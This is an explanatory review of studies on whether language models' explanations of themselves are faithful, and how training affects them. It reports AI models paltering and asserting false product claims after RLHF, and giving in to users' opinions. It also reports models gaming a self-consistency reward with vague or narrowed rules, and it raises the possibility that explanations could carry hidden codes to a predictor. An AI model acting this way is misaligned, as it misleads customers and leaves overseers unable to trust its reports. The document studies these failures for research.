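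In the main test, an AI shop assistant knows the features of three products, while the customer sees only the prices. One customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, Llama 2 replied that the panel type was not specified for two of the sets. After RLHF, it said that those two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality". The second answer sounds more helpful but leaves out the information about the panel type that the customer needed.

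The table shows how much more often each kind of text appeared after RLHF, according to an AI judge. The paper gives the increases as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points.

| | Virtual shop | Advice from 100 kinds of assistant | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

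Satisfaction rose at the same time. More than 80% of answers in the shop received the top rating, an increase of 48 points.

The models still seem to track the truth after RLHF. Liang and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to a statement with whether it asserted that statement to the customer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the two, so it is 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. When Llama 3 had information that the cheapest product lacked a feature the customer wanted, it claimed otherwise 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards.

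These results are a warning about training on approval, but only indirect evidence about how models explain themselves. The answers described products, not the model's own behaviour, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction in a setting where the truth was often disappointing. People also barely agreed on what counted as each kind of text (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the AI judge matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on how well customers chose, but paltering measurably worsened their choices, and this harm nearly doubled after RLHF.

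### Rewarding correct predictions

Developers could instead reward explanations for what they let someone predict. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the simulatability test into a training method for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer:

1. The researchers pair each question with an altered version. In one setting, the original contains a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the altered version leaves it out. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking about a different mineral or changing "most" to "least".
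2. The model answers both questions.
3. A predictor, which is another language model, reads the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the altered question.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, up to ten times, until the predictor gets it right.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Cases where the reasoning changed the predictor's answer count for more.

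The researchers repeat the last four steps for up to six rounds.

For hints, the predictor's score is the square root of the share of hint-driven answers it catches multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly identifies as not hint-driven. Training raised this score by about 35 points on general-knowledge questions and by at least 31 on four other sets. On one of those sets, the predictor caught 12% of hint-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because a predictor that attributed every answer to the hint would also catch all the hint-driven ones.

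The trained reasoning is easy to read. One user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and said they thought it wasn't. The trained model argued that it was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model still gave in, but a reader could now see that it had.

Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone, which only rewards successful reasoning the model happens to produce, took more than ten. Rewriting also worked better on kinds of hint that were absent from training (81% against 67%). It made the reasoning more informative without making it longer (137 words before training and 133 after), whereas reinforcement learning alone lengthened it to 187 words.

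### Why 35 points became 2

On the general questions, training improved the predictor's accuracy by only about 2 points, whereas the share of hint-dependent answers caught rose from 12% to 87%. The two figures are on different scales, which exaggerates the contrast, but most of the difference is real. If a third of answers depended on a hint, that rise would add 25 points to accuracy.

Only some of the 2-point improvement came from better explanations. The benefit of reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one of the four sets and from 1.5 to 3.0 on another. On the other two, the predictor improved without reading the reasoning, so the model's answers had simply become easier to predict. A fifth set showed no improvement.

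The most likely reason for the gap is that hints made it clear what the model's explanation should mention. A hint is easy to spot and the altered question always removes it, whereas the altered version of a general question could change anything. Hase and Potts tested this by putting the hint only in the altered question, so the model had to say in advance how it would respond to a hint it had not seen, and it ended up guessing which hint to discuss. General questions also provided less corrected reasoning to train on, since rewriting fixed nearly all the failed reasoning about hints but at most 70% to 80% of the failed reasoning about general questions.

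The 35-point result therefore shows that a model can learn to disclose an influence its developers already suspect. But the 2-point result gives little reason to expect its explanations to reveal influences nobody thought to train on, and Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two settings.

The method worked poorly even on closely related hints that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained a model directly on these, its score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. They suggest this may be partly because language models have trouble with negation.

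### Predicting is easier to teach than explaining

Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on a much wider range of causes, using the prompt edits that CHIVE had tested. Each model reread its own conversations and predicted, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. The training set for each model had more than 36,000 examples.

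Both models became much better at this on new cases, including conversations from a source they had not trained on. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. They also became better at judging whether a planted hint had decided their answer, although their training had not targeted hints. This transfer was broader than Hase and Potts found, but the models were giving yes-or-no answers, not explanations. The skill also may not involve introspection, because a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well.

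Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full explanations, listing the causes of a behaviour and the experiments supporting them. The table shows how often each model attributed its verdict on a moral question to the user's stated opinion.

| | 8B, opinion mattered | 8B, opinion didn't matter | 397B, opinion mattered | 397B, opinion didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, before training | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
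| Yes or no, after training | 82% | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| Explanation, before training | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Explanation, after training | 84% | 82% | 61% | 31% |

With training, the small model's explanations went from almost never mentioning the opinion to mentioning it most of the time, whether or not it had influenced the model. They looked more candid but were about as uninformative as before. The large model's explanations did improve.

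On ordinary behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. Untrained explanations had helped neither. One possible cause is that the models learned to imitate reports of measured results, such as an error occurring "about 87% of the time", from experiments an investigator had run. A model that writes such a report without running experiments has to guess the results. Karvonen and colleagues add that their tests may understate what the models learned, since a correct explanation often won't address the edit being tested.

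*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) rewards accuracy more directly. It gives a Qwen model a separate "observer" role to answer questions about the model's usual role as an assistant. Part of the training uses CHIVE-style edits and rewards the observer for accurately estimating how often a behaviour will occur. On five new tests, such as spotting lies and flattery, the observer's average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant and 0.828 for a more capable model that read the transcript.

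That score comes from the probabilities the observer gave to fixed answers without reasoning first. When it did reason first, it scored 0.823, though the researchers mainly blame the coarser way it then had to state its estimate. They did not test its free-form answers, so the study doesn't show whether its explanations improved.

Two outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's internals, but both models also did worse than the outside model without this training, so the training may just have suited them badly. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage from such access.

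### Optimising the test itself

Any score can stop measuring what researchers wanted once they use it as a reward. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) rewarded a Llama model when its stated rules matched its behaviour. In early attempts, the model often ended up claiming that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which judges could reconcile with almost anything it did.

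Pres and colleagues responded by requiring each rule to state what the model would and would not write, and by using judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, who should disagree about vague rules. They tested the rules on 400 requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a predictor that had not been part of the training. The normalised simulatability gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81.

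Another of their results is less convincing. Gemini wrote new requests that the model would refuse if it followed the rules, and the share it refused rose from 36% to 92%. But some of the trained rules had narrowed to extreme cases. Asked how it handled requests about human control over AI, the model now said that it would not explain how to hack credit cards. It then wrote a company policy giving an AI assistant "ultimate control" over projects, and all eight judges found this consistent with the rule. A request based on such a rule would probably be about hacking credit cards, which many models would refuse anyway.

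Training could also produce text that helps one predictor but not people. In the worst case, the model would signal its next answer through quirks of wording, as the classifier might have done by using commas and full stops as a code. The confession about the donut is clearly not a code, but the small gains on general questions are harder to interpret.

Researchers could look for this with predictors that weren't used in training, including stronger models and models from other families. If Karvonen and colleagues had used only weak predictors, their trained explanations would have looked like a success. Researchers could also have a separate model paraphrase each explanation before it goes to the predictor, which should preserve a reason but break a code that depends on exact wording. They also need a predictor that is given no explanation, to detect whether the model has merely become more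 predictable.

The altered inputs should include kinds of change that were absent from training, and they should fall on both sides of any boundary an explanation describes. When Pres and colleagues trained a Qwen model that rarely refused anything, vague rules could score as well as specific ones because there were few refusals to predict. The observer's training helps guard against generic answers by including multiple-choice questions about the assistant's next reply. The wrong options are other models' replies to the same prompt, so describing what any competent model would write is not enough to identify the right one.

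The most direct check is to give people the explanations. Hase and Potts, Karvonen and colleagues, and Pres and colleagues all measured language models' predictions, and these models may gain more from the same explanations than people do.
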